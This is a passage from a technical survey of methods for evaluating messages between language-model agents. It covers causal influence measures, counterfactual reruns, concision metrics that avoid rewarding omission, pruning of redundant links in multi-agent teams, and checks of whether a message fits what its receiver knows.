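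Asking first does not always help. A program packed all 64 manual entries into about 30 tokens of hexadecimal digits, and that single message did as well as a question and a reply. Agents can also fail to ask. In 32 of 50 exchanges between Gemma agents, the code never reached the agent with the manual. The pair got 35 cases right, compared with 37 for sending entries blindly. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader.

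The test of whether the receiver uses a message removed the need to select which facts to send. A manual of 1,024 entries, packed in the same way, fitted within 256 tokens, so the 27B model received every fact it needed. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and left the prompts unchanged, it answered all 25. Three errors are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a receiver can fail even when the message is complete.

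These experiments suggest how to diagnose a failed run. The evaluator first checks whether the receiver got all the necessary facts. If it did, it probably mishandled them. If it did not, the evaluator gives the same receiver all the facts and tries again. Success would then suggest that the missing facts caused the failure.

The sender may still not be to blame for a missing fact. When the Qwen agents took turns discussing the orders and deliveries, every error followed a missing fact. But the instructions had advised the first speaker to send at most two facts when three were relevant, although all three would have fitted within its allowance. In most of these tests, senders could not misstate a fact because a program copied out the ones they selected. In ordinary dialogue, an evaluator also has to check that the facts delivered are true.

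### Positive signalling and positive listening

That diagnosis depends on knowing which facts are sufficient, and for many tasks nobody has such a list. A less demanding approach asks whether the messages depend on what the sender sees, and whether the receiver's behaviour depends on the messages. It comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward and may invent their own signals, so an evaluator can't simply read what they say. Lowe and colleagues gave the two properties their names:

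- Positive signalling: the sender's messages are statistically dependent on its observations or its actions.
- Positive listening: at least one message makes the receiver behave differently from how it would behave with a blank message.

Speaker consistency, one measure of signalling, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, so it leaves out the receiver. The mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action includes the receiver, but it can miss listening that depends on context. In the connector example, suppose the receiver accepts the delivery only if the type it hears matches the type in the box. Over many orders, it accepts half the time after hearing "type A" and half the time after hearing "type B". The mutual information is then zero, even though every decision depends on the message.

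The causal influence of communication avoids this by holding each situation fixed while the message changes. For one situation it is

Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)]

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m, and p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after reading it, with everything else it sees unchanged. The average of p(a | m) over messages, weighted by p(m), is p(a). The evaluator repeats the calculation in many situations and takes the mean. If the receiver ignores the messages, p(a | m) equals p(a) and the result is zero. If two equally likely messages lead with certainty to two different actions, the result is 1 bit.

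Lowe and colleagues used these measures on pairs of agents playing simple games. In each round, both agents saw new random payoffs, exchanged signals from a small set, and then chose their actions at the same time. Speaker consistency was 0.20 nats in games with two actions per player and 0.51 nats in games with four, whereas random signals scored close to zero.

The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each signal with a random one before it reached the partner. Speaker consistency was practically the same, at 0.20 and 0.49, although communication was now impossible. This happened because a single neural network produced both the action and the signal, so the two became related by accident. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.03 and 0.12.

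Causal influence correctly showed that changing the signal had almost no effect on the partner's action in 89% of the smallest games and more than 97% of the larger ones. The published figures are easy to misread because the value for no influence is the logarithm of the number of possible signals, not zero. The average of 1.408 nats for the smallest games is only 0.022 nats above that value.

Both agents could see both players' payoffs, and the signals added almost nothing to that information, so the agents had little reason to listen. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often signalling occurs without listening when agents have private information to share.

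Language models can respond even to messages with no obvious meaning. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents exchange lists of ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate in four classic games. They calculated the mutual information between the number an agent received most often and the action it took. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the messages between runs and repeated the calculation.

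None of 53 tests found a significant association when a random-number generator supplied the numbers, but 21 of 60 did when the agents wrote them as messages. The result was similar (23 of 57) when the agents were only told to output random numbers, so receivers can be sensitive to text that nobody meant as a message. However, these correlations don't establish that the messages affected the choices. The second agent wrote its list after reading the first agent's, so the first list may have influenced both the second list and the first agent's later choice. Ruling this out requires changing the message directly.

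### Changing a message and rerunning the receiver

With language models, this is fairly easy to do:

1. Save everything the receiver had read before the message, so that every rerun starts from the same point.
2. Rerun the receiver several times with the original message, to see how much its actions vary anyway.
3. Remove the message, leave a neutral placeholder, and rerun the receiver the same number of times.
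4. Swap in a message of similar length from a different case, and rerun it again.
5. Replace one fact in the original message, and rerun it again.
6. Compare how often the receiver takes each action under each condition.

Removal measures the effect of having the message at all. The swap tests whether its content matters, and the replacement tests whether the receiver follows a particular fact. The placeholder is a precaution. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a blank message, even if the real messages contained nothing useful.

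Suppose the receiver knows the faulty server is in the east and reads "rack A, old". In 20 reruns, it restarts the right machine 18 times and one other machine twice. In 20 reruns without the message, it restarts each of the four eastern servers five times. A simple measure of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. Here it is 0.65, so 65% of the choices would have to change to turn one pattern into the other. Two batches of reruns with the same message will also differ a little by chance, and that difference serves as a baseline. If replacing "old" with "new" makes the receiver restart the new server in rack A, the receiver is using that word.

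Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, ran an experiment of this kind on five benchmarks with five receivers, each of which had its own evidence. The researchers hid the sender's message, showed it, or reversed its conclusion while keeping its citations and layout. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, reversing a correct conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it.

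The receivers clearly used the messages, sometimes when they should not have. In 297 (11%) of the 2,667 cases that a receiver could solve alone, the message led it to a wrong answer. In the worst combination, the rate was 32%. The researchers checked 82 of these errors, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

When receivers had their own evidence, messages changed their accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. Some messages corrected errors and others caused them, so the effects cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the messages hardly mattered.

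A message with a wrong conclusion can still help its receiver. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on one benchmark, its messages with wrong answers lowered accuracy by 23 points on questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19 points on questions the receiver could not. When these messages helped, the correct answer usually appeared somewhere in the sender's reasoning.

Some of the change in a receiver's answers after a message may come from running the model again. To check this, Gong and colleagues gave receivers the same number of model calls with and without the message. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini went from a right answer to a wrong one 17 times with the message and twice without it.

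Irrelevant text can also change answers, and some of the changes will be improvements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, calculated how much accuracy would rise if someone could always pick the better answer from the runs with and without a message. They repeated this with two placebos: a message written for another question, and the same question with its answer options reordered. After they matched the placebos to the real messages by how many answers changed, the placebos reproduced a median of 76% of the apparent gain. Questions answered correctly only with a message are therefore weak evidence that its content helped, and evaluators should subtract the number answered correctly only with a placebo.

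Swapping a message for one from another question is a harsher comparison than removing it, because the wrong message can mislead the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a swap test on agents that send internal numerical states instead of text. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a swapped one. The 34-point gap between the right and swapped messages shows that the receiver depended heavily on the content. But the right message raised accuracy by only about 8 points over no message, which is the better estimate of its value.

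Some of these tests need no answer key, because the evaluator only counts how often the answer changes. Li and colleagues used this to let receivers skip messages when they were already confident. In one pairing, a Llama model skipped the message on 68% of new science questions. Skipping changed 1.9% of those answers, so most messages in that pairing made no difference to the answer. It also preserved 3.24 of the 3.41 points gained from messages.

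### When probabilities are hard to obtain

Causal influence and the other information measures require the receiver's probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator with access to the model's internals can read these probabilities directly. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed a message or shuffled its words and compared the log probability of each candidate answer before and after. This comparison can detect a message that makes the receiver more confident without changing its choice. For the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected an answer and 1.2% introduced an error.

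Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and open tasks such as writing software have no short list of possible answers. The evaluator can instead rerun the receiver and count its actions, after grouping them into a few categories, such as which file it edits or whether it asks a question. These counts miss any effect that doesn't move the receiver from one category to another. Asking the receiver to state its probabilities takes less computation, but the receiver may overstate its certainty.

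Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. If a receiver succeeds in six of ten reruns with one message and four of ten with another, the estimate is positive, even though the difference could easily be chance. Because the estimate can never be negative, these chance differences don't average out to zero. Shuffling the messages between runs, as Buscemi and colleagues did, shows how large an estimate chance alone produces.

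### Effects that appear many turns later

Comparing only the receiver's next action misses messages that matter later. For example, a warning about a full disk may change nothing until the agents try to save a file ten turns later. To capture such effects, the evaluator has to replace the message and rerun everything that follows.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, explain when an evaluator can test a different message by replaying part of a run. If the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and the order of speakers, the evaluator can return to any point, insert the new message and let the agents finish. The average result is an unbiased estimate of what that message would have achieved. The estimate may be biased if something outside the log has changed, such as a website or a deleted file.

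Their method compares a message with others the same sender might have written, whereas removal compares it with silence. A sender that always gives the same good advice will therefore score well under removal but zero under their method. Chen and colleagues also calculate the mutual information between the message they insert and the response that follows. This is a counterpart to causal influence for messages too varied to list in full.

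Such estimates are noisy. Suppose an evaluator compares four alternative messages, reruns each four times, and every run has an even chance of success. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the standard error of one message's estimated effect is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 133 reruns per message. The ranking of messages is more stable. In a two-agent team solving mathematics problems, rankings from four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 reruns had a correlation of only 0.73.

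### When either of two messages would do

Suppose two agents both tell the receiver that the faulty server is in the east. A test that removes one message at a time would score both as useless, because removing either changes nothing while the other remains. But if both were removed, the receiver would have to guess the region.

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, deals with this by measuring necessity and sufficiency separately. Let h(S) be how strongly the receiver favours an action, measured as log odds, when it sees only the set of messages S. If M is the full set, then for message i

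necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

| What the action requires | Necessary messages | Messages sufficient alone | Smallest removal that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| A and B | A and B | none | A or B |
| A or B | none | A and B | both A and B |
| A, with either B or C | A | none | A |

The last row would apply if one agent gave the region and rack while two others each gave the server's age. Neither message about age is necessary or sufficient, so the evaluator has to test combinations of messages to detect their value.

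Redundancy of this kind also occurs outside constructed examples. Chidichimo replayed conversations from a meeting-scheduling task in which some agents had repeatedly made a false claim about a participant. Removing the single most necessary message barely reduced the false answers, but removing a selected group of messages nearly eliminated them. The method searches combinations within a shortlist of at most eight messages and was less effective in longer conversations. It was also less reliable at identifying the complete set of responsible messages than at finding a removal that worked.

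Another solution is to share the credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a message's average contribution across every possible order of adding the messages. If two messages are interchangeable, whichever is added first accounts for the whole effect, so each gets half the credit on average. *MeClear* (2026) proves the corresponding result for harmful items in an agent's memory, where removing either of two redundant items has no effect but the Shapley value assigns blame to both. This method requires many reruns, since ten messages have 1,024 subsets and each subset needs several.

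Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to avoid the reruns. A language model reads the log of one run and traces which earlier statements support each part of the final answer, and a program uses these links to calculate each agent's share of the credit. For a team of three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every subset of agents, and the two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81. The shares depend on the language model's judgement of which statements support the answer. In more complex teams, an agent could also receive little credit even though the score dropped sharply when the researchers disrupted its work.

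## Measuring concision without rewarding omission

A message can change what the receiver does and still be much longer than it needs to be. Evaluators measure length by counting different things, and which of two agents is more concise can depend on what they count. A message may also be short only because it leaves out something the receiver needs.

### What to count

Words are the easiest unit for comparing people with models. Tokens are closer to what a model provider charges for, but different models divide text differently. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) estimate about 1.3 tokens per word. They stated their length limits in words because the models seemed able to count only words. The models kept to these limits except in conversations about chess, perhaps because a square's name, such as "A8", takes more tokens than an ordinary word.

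Some tokens also carry more information than others. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) therefore weights each token by how surprising it is, using −log₂ of the probability that a reference model gives it after the preceding text. A token with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10. A stock phrase such as "thank you for your message" adds very few bits, although the receiver still has to process every token of it. The total is therefore a better estimate of how much new material a message contains than of the resources needed to send it.

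The number of turns matters because each one adds delay and a language model normally rereads the whole conversation before it replies. Suppose two agents exchange 256 tokens. If they send two messages of 128 tokens, the second agent reads 128 tokens before replying. If they send 16 messages of 16 tokens, they read 16 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 1,920 tokens in total before replying.

In larger teams, the number of readers matters too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, compare two counts:

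- Edge-passing tokens: the length of each agent's output multiplied by the number of agents that receive it. A 100-token message to five agents counts as 500.
- Prompt tokens: everything each agent reads at every model call, including its instructions and all earlier messages it can see.

Prompt tokens track monetary cost more closely, and they include text that no agent needed to read. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review teams of five agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, of which 29–38% was context read by agents that did not act on it.

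These message counts exclude hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. In the error-code task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, asking for the relevant entry delivered 28 tokens to other agents, while sending entries blindly delivered 61. But asking used 12,203 tokens across all model calls, compared with 4,680 for sending blindly. With the packed manual of 1,024 entries, asking delivered about a ninth as many tokens but used eight times as many overall. Part of the gap in total tokens arises because a program chose or packed the entries in the one-message versions, so only the reader was a language model.

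*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) divides an agent system's tokens into input, reasoning, communication, external (such as retrieved documents) and output tokens. Only communication tokens measure how concise messages are, but an evaluator should also report the total. Otherwise an agent can look concise by sending cryptic messages that its partner needs thousands of tokens to work out.

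### Why bits per token misleads

Since informativeness has a unit, it is tempting to divide it by length and call the result efficiency. The eight-server example shows what goes wrong. Here each word and comma counts as one token:

| Message | Tokens | Bits | Bits per token | Chance of restarting the right server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "east" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 25% |
| "east, rack A" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
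| "east, rack A, old" | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 100% |

"East" has twice the ratio of the complete message, although it leaves four candidates. The other two messages have equal ratios, even though one succeeds twice as often as the other. Adding a fact lowers the ratio whenever that fact takes more tokens per bit than the message so far, whether or not the receiver needs it to act. A sender that maximises the ratio will therefore state only the fact that takes the fewest tokens per bit.

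Published efficiency scores have the same flaw. *GenericAgent* (2026) divides accuracy by millions of tokens used. On one benchmark, an agent that completed 85% of tasks with 1.25 million tokens scored 0.68, while another that completed all of them with 2.08 million scored 0.48. These tokens include everything the agents processed, not just messages, but the ratio still ranks the less accurate agent higher, and would do so however serious its failures were.

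### Comparing cost only among sufficient messages

A better approach is to include the cost of failure. Let C(m) be the length of message m in tokens, and let F be the harm done by a failure, expressed as the number of tokens one would pay to avoid it. The expected cost of sending m is

C(m) + F × [1 − P(success | m)]

The complete message never leads to failure, so its expected penalty is just its length, 6 tokens. The expected penalty is 1 + 0.75F for "east", 4 + 0.5F for "east, rack A", and 0.875F for silence. The complete message has the lowest penalty once F exceeds 6/0.875, or about 6.9 tokens. F is far higher than that when failure means restarting a healthy server.

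As F grows, any message with a chance of failure eventually scores worse than any message without one, however long the safe message is. Among messages that never lead to failure, the second term is zero, so only length matters. When F is large, the evaluator should therefore first check whether each message is sufficient, then compare lengths only among those that are.

A workable standard is that the receiver succeeds about as often with the message as with all the facts, within a margin the evaluator sets in advance. Requiring that a message never lead to failure is too strict, because receivers make mistakes even with good messages. The test should use the actual receiver, since a message can contain every fact and still be too dense for a particular model to read reliably.

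In a dialogue, the receiver may need several messages to choose a correct action. The evaluator should then test for joint sufficiency, which means that all the messages the receiver gets are together enough for that choice. It should count the tokens in the whole exchange, including any turns spent clarifying a vague message. If the receiver already knows that the fault is in the east, the four-token message "rack A, old" is sufficient.

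An insufficient exchange should get no concision score, and the evaluator should report separately how often each agent's exchanges were sufficient. Averaging the length of each agent's sufficient exchanges can still make an agent that manages only the easy cases look concise, because easy cases need fewer words. The evaluator should therefore compare two agents on cases where both agents' exchanges were sufficient.

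A perfect score for concision is harder to define. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) proves that reaching a given accuracy requires a minimum expected number of tokens, which depends on how much information each token can carry. This is another reason to hold accuracy fixed before comparing lengths. But the minimum is a poor standard for ordinary English. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, so one token could identify any of the eight servers if both agents had agreed on a code. A fairer standard is the shortest sufficient message that any tested agent or person sent at the same stage of the partnership, since partners may develop shorter names as they work together.

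Many tasks have a range of possible scores rather than a single correct action. For these tasks, an evaluator can compare how many tokens systems need to reach the same score. *AIM* (2026) makes this comparison between its automated research system and the strongest rival. The system needed fewer tokens to reach the rival's best score on nine of ten tasks, and 3.4 times fewer on one of them.

### A fixed budget spread over more turns

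MT-PingEval, from February 2026, takes the opposite approach by fixing the number of tokens the agents may exchange and measuring how well they do. Each player can send up to 128 tokens, and the combined 256 are divided equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player summarises what it knows and the other answers. With 16 turns, each message can have only 16 tokens, but the players can ask questions and respond to the answers.

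In principle, extra turns should never hurt, because players can always spread a two-turn conversation over more turns. Extra turns should help if a game rewards asking the right question.

The benchmark has five games, with 1,000 examples of each:

| Game | Private information | Task | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Each player sees one position from the same game | Say which position came first | Some improvement for Gemini models without thinking; weaker models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing |
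| COVR | Each player sees one image | Answer a question about both images | Mostly flat |
| MD3 | One player sees a photograph, the other sees six | Find the matching photograph or say there is none | Every model got worse |
| Tangram | One player sees a geometric figure, the other sees four | Find the matching figure or say there is none | Every model got worse |
| Name-game | Each player has a list of 9, 16 or 25 people | Find the one person on both lists | Large improvement, mostly from guessing |

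The main experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma3-12B, Qwen-VL8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models played both with and without hidden reasoning ("thinking"), which did not count against the budget. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly substitute for private reasoning. The gains in the name game are weak evidence about conversation because the models usually proposed one person per turn, so more turns gave them more guesses. With 16 turns, a program that proposed random people from its list beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

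The losses in the two image-matching games came mainly from stopping early. On MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when allowed 16, although the prompt encouraged players to keep talking until they were sure. Each player sent fewer tokens as the turn limit rose. Scoring concision by token count alone would therefore rank the conversations with a 16-turn limit as the most concise, although they were the least accurate.

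Extra turns brought no consistent improvement on COVR, MD3 or Tangram even when Eisenstein and colleagues kept the tokens per turn constant, so that more turns meant a larger total budget. The rigid division of the budget may explain some of the losses, since a player could not write one long description followed by several short questions. But the models also left much of their budget unused.

The chess games show how much the choice of facts matters. The number of pieces on a board and the location of the most advanced pawns usually reveal which position came first, and a player can state them in a few words. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro counted pieces, and it sometimes miscounted. Other models listed the positions of seemingly random pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lengthened its messages with apologies, which appeared in about a fifth of its eight-turn chess conversations when it used thinking.

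### Dense wording is not a substitute

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the better models packed more content into their words. Their measure of lexical density is

100 × (content words / all words) × novelty

Content words are what remains after removing common words such as "the" and fillers such as "um". To calculate novelty, they gave each word in an utterance a weight of

(times the word appears in the utterance) × log(n / d)

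where n is the number of utterances in the dialogue and d is the number that contain the word. They averaged the nonzero weights in each utterance, then averaged across utterances.

Density did not track success. In chess, Gemma3-12B used the densest language but did no better than guessing. It used phrases such as "strong central pawn structure", which contain many content words but don't help establish which position came first. Density also had no consistent relationship with the number of turns.

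On MD3, people scored about 25 and the models between 40 and 70, although people identified the right photograph more often. One reason is that the people were speaking, and in 89% of their dialogues someone said "okay", "um" or something similar.

The formula also penalises useful repetition. If a sender says "rack A" and the receiver repeats it to confirm, every repeated word has a weight of log(2/2), or zero, so the confirmation scores zero for novelty. A conversation that changes topic at every turn will score well. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that stopping early also raises the score. An evaluator could use lexical density to choose which messages to check for padding, but a low score does not show that a message is padded.

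### Did people use fewer tokens?

The human dialogues came from an earlier study that used the same sets of photographs. People succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models, though the conditions differed in ways that could favour either side. People had 12 distractor images instead of six, which made the task harder, and had five minutes to solve as many examples as they could. But they had no limit on words or turns, and every example had a matching photograph.

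Eisenstein and colleagues also conclude that people used far fewer tokens than the models, but their figures do not establish this. People averaged 10.6 words per turn and 5.5 turns, or about 60 words per dialogue for both speakers together. The models' figure covers only one player and is below 50 tokens in every setting except GPT-4o with two turns. Two model players could therefore have used almost 100 tokens.

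At 1.3 tokens per word, the people's 60 words are about 78 tokens. If each model player used nearly 50 tokens, people used about a fifth fewer than the two models combined. If each used fewer than 39, the models were briefer. If the models' figure is also in words, that threshold is 30 per player. The comparison is better evidence that people communicated accurately without using many words than that they used fewer words than the models.

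### Links a team can do without

Another way to look for waste is to block messages between some agents and check whether the team does worse. Researchers represent the team as a network in which each link carries one agent's output to another. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as redundant if the same agents could do at least as well without some of its links, and it calls those links redundant too.

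They tested this with four GPT-3.5-turbo agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Randomly removing 10–30% of the links raised performance by up to 2.83%. Their method, AgentPrune, learns a weight for each link from a few runs and removes the links with low weights. It reduced token use in existing systems by 28.1–72.8%. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removes whole agents from some rounds. Compared with the best earlier methods, it used 21.6% fewer prompt tokens and 18.4% fewer generated tokens, and scored 1.14 points higher.

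This definition of redundancy is based on the final score rather than the content of the messages. A link can be redundant because it repeats known facts, because the receiver ignores it, or because the task never needed a team. A link can also look redundant by chance. A network with 12 links has 4,096 possible subsets, so when scores vary between runs, at least one subset will probably happen to match the full network's score.

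The current version of this work tests links one at a time. In August 2026, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, blocked each link in turn, ran the team five times with and without it, and compared the scores. They also measured whether the final answers became less consistent. From these results they trained a small network to predict which links and agents a new team could lose. The table shows the effect on teams of Qwen3-8B agents, averaged over six benchmarks and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

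| Links removed | Agents removed | Tokens | Average accuracy (points) | HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | −1.7% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 75% | None | −5.3% | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 25% | 20% | −25.1% | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| 50% | 20% | −23.3% | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 25% | 40% | −42.6% | −0.9 | −6.5 |

Removing three-quarters of the links saved only about 5% of tokens, because every agent still did its own reasoning. The number of links is therefore a poor measure of token use. Most of the savings came from removing agents, but removing 40% of them lowered the code generation score by 6.5 points. The researchers suggest that different agents contribute different parts of the writing and checking in that task.

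HumanEval had only 124 problems in this test, so 6.5 points is about eight problems and the 2.3-point gain is about three. The researchers also chose the best setting in the table after seeing these results, which gave it an advantage. They then used it unchanged with three other ways of designing teams, where accuracy rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points and token use fell by 20.1–25.6%. Those results are better evidence that modest pruning does no harm. The savings exclude the tokens used in the trial runs needed to find the links.

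As with messages, if two links carry the same fact, testing them one at a time can make each look useless, so a method may remove both. Li, He and colleagues guard against this by running the pruned team as a whole.

A September 2026 re-test gives more reason for caution about the older methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran five of them, including AgentPrune and AgentDropout but not the August method, on the same teams with the same models. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average, compared with 0.44 points when a similar amount of structure was removed at random. The average fell because one method cut a crucial link in one team and lost 86 points on mathematics problems. The other four gained about 0.2 points on average, while their random counterparts lost about 0.5. But repeated runs on MMLU varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points, which is as large as most of the reported gains.

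The same re-test shows why it matters what is counted. AgentPrune removed links but added a final agent that read everyone's output, so prompt tokens rose by an average of about 1,900 per question. A method called AGP did cut prompt tokens sharply, but in one case it cut them by 98% and lost 17 points on HumanEval. On a different coding benchmark, a team of six agents read about 30 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored the same 50%. Pruning that team without losing accuracy would prove very little, because the task did not need a team.

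### Repetition as protection against error

A team can also lose something by cutting messages that look redundant. Suppose a receiver misreads a fact 10% of the time. If it gets three copies, reads each independently and goes with the majority, it fails only when it misreads at least two:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. In a test that removes one copy from a single run, the result would usually stay the same, so the copy would be counted as redundant. *HACO* (2026) describes redundancy as a common way to make systems reliable, though one that uses more tokens and time.

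The receiver can get the same failure rate with fewer copies on average by comparing two and asking for a third only when they disagree, which happens 18% of the time. It fails if it misreads both copies (1%) or if they disagree and it misreads the third (18% × 10% = 1.8%). The total is again 2.8%, with an average of 2.18 copies instead of three.

However, these calculations assume that the errors are independent, and errors by one model rarely are. If the errors of n attempts have a correlation of ρ with each other, the attempts are worth about

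n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) derives for voting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two attempts by the same model at estimating quantities. Thirty attempts were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones.

Suppose the receiver reads all three copies the same way a fraction ρ of the time and reads them independently otherwise. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.1ρ + 0.028(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.906, that is 9.3%, barely below the 10% error rate of a single copy. Misread messages may be less correlated than estimates, but even at ρ = 0.5 the error rate would be 6.4%.

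Using different models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judging the same items were worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

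These studies concern answering questions rather than reading messages. The cause of a misreading also affects whether repetition helps. If a receiver takes "(1,2)" to mean column 1, row 2, sending "(1,2)" again will produce the same mistake, whereas "row 1, column 2" would correct it. Repetition should help more when a message is lost or damaged, because a fault in one delivery need not affect the next. A better model may not help much in those cases. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into messages between agents and found that changing the model recovered at most 4.5% of the failures, while switching to a flat arrangement of agents recovered 19.3–27.0%. The experiment did not test repetition separately, so it does not show how much a second copy would have helped.

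An evaluator can measure the value of repetition by introducing the kinds of error expected in use and rerunning the receiver with one copy of a message, two identical copies, and two copies in different words. If the second copy reduces the receiver's errors, it helps make the exchange sufficient, and the evaluator should not count its tokens as waste.

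## Measuring whether a message fits what its receiver knows

A message can contain everything the receiver needs and still fit the receiver badly. It may repeat what the receiver can already see, mix guesses with facts, or express more certainty than the evidence supports. An evaluator who controls what each agent sees can check for most of these faults one fact at a time.

### Checking each stated fact

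The evaluator splits a message into single facts and checks whether the sender's private view supports each fact, whether the receiver already has it, and whether the receiver needs it for its next action. The evaluator then lists any facts the receiver needed but did not get.

Suppose the receiver knows from an alarm that the faulty server is in the east, and the sender knows about the alarm. The sender's logs show an old server in the east, in rack A, with a fan replaced in March. The sender writes "east, rack A, new, fan replaced in March".

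| Stated fact | In the sender's view | Receiver already has it | Receiver needs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "east" | Yes | Yes | No | Redundant |
| "rack A" | Yes | No | Yes | Useful |
| "new" | No | No | No | False |
| "fan replaced in March" | Yes | No | No | Irrelevant |

The message also omits "old", which the receiver needs. The false fact breaks Grice's maxim of quality, the irrelevant one breaks relation, and the omission and the redundant fact break quantity. Manner needs a separate test, because a list of facts does not show whether the wording is ambiguous. The evaluator can show the message to the receiver several times, ask which server it refers to, and count the different answers.

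A message's quality depends on the evidence available to the sender, not on the true state of the world. If the logs wrongly list the server as new, a sender that writes "new" has reported its evidence honestly. The receiver will still restart the wrong machine, so the evaluator should record such errors separately.

These checks judge one message at a time. To test whether a sender adapts to its receiver, the evaluator can keep the facts the same and change only what the sender believes about the receiver. An agent that sends the same message whether or not its receiver has seen the alarm is not adapting. Wu and Cai review experiments that changed people's beliefs about their partners in this way. In one, people borrowed more of a computer's wording when they were led to think it was a basic system rather than an advanced one.

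### Two conditions for a usable instruction

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, turn the maxims into formal conditions and test them on a building task. The target structure is made of large Lego blocks, in three layers on a 3×3 grid. Three agents, the directors, each see one side of the target that no other agent sees. In each turn, all three give an instruction, and a fourth agent, the builder, either acts on one of them by placing or removing a single block or asks for clarification. All four agents see the board. The simulator comes from *CRAFT*.

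An instruction is fully actionable if it meets two conditions:

- Admissibility: everything it states is true in the director's private view, and at least one thing it states is not already true on the board.
- Recoverability: the ratio below equals 1.

|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)|

U is the set of facts the message states, D is the set of facts in the director's view, and W is the set of facts already true on the board. D \ W is the set of facts the director could still usefully state. The numerator counts the stated facts that match the director's view, and the denominator counts every fact in either U or D \ W. If the wording allows several readings, U includes the facts from all of them, so ambiguity lowers the ratio.

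If three facts are outstanding, a message that states two of them scores 2/3, and one that states all three scores 1. Adding a false fact to the complete message lowers its score to 3/4.

Adding a true fact that is already visible on the board has no such effect. If the fact is also in the director's view, it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so a complete message still scores 4/4 and an incomplete one scores higher. For example, a message with two outstanding facts scores 2/3, but adding one visible fact raises the score to 3/4, and adding six raises it to 8/9.

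The paper's appendix confirms that the ratio does not penalise this kind of padding. It defines padding as stating something outside the sender's private view, which is also its condition for breaking the maxim of quality, so a message that loses points for padding has already failed the admissibility condition. VanderHoeven and colleagues allow familiar facts because a director may need to mention a block on the board to explain where a new one goes. That is a good reason to allow one landmark, but the ratio does not distinguish between one landmark and a full description of the board.

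The ratio is also too strict for a single message. Each director sees nine positions. If each position counts as one fact, a correct instruction about one block on an empty board scores 1/9, even though the builder can place only one block per turn. The appendix removes facts that the director stated in earlier turns, but this does not change the score of the first instruction.

Counting only the facts needed for the next action, and reporting two numbers, avoids both problems:

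coverage = needed facts stated / all needed facts

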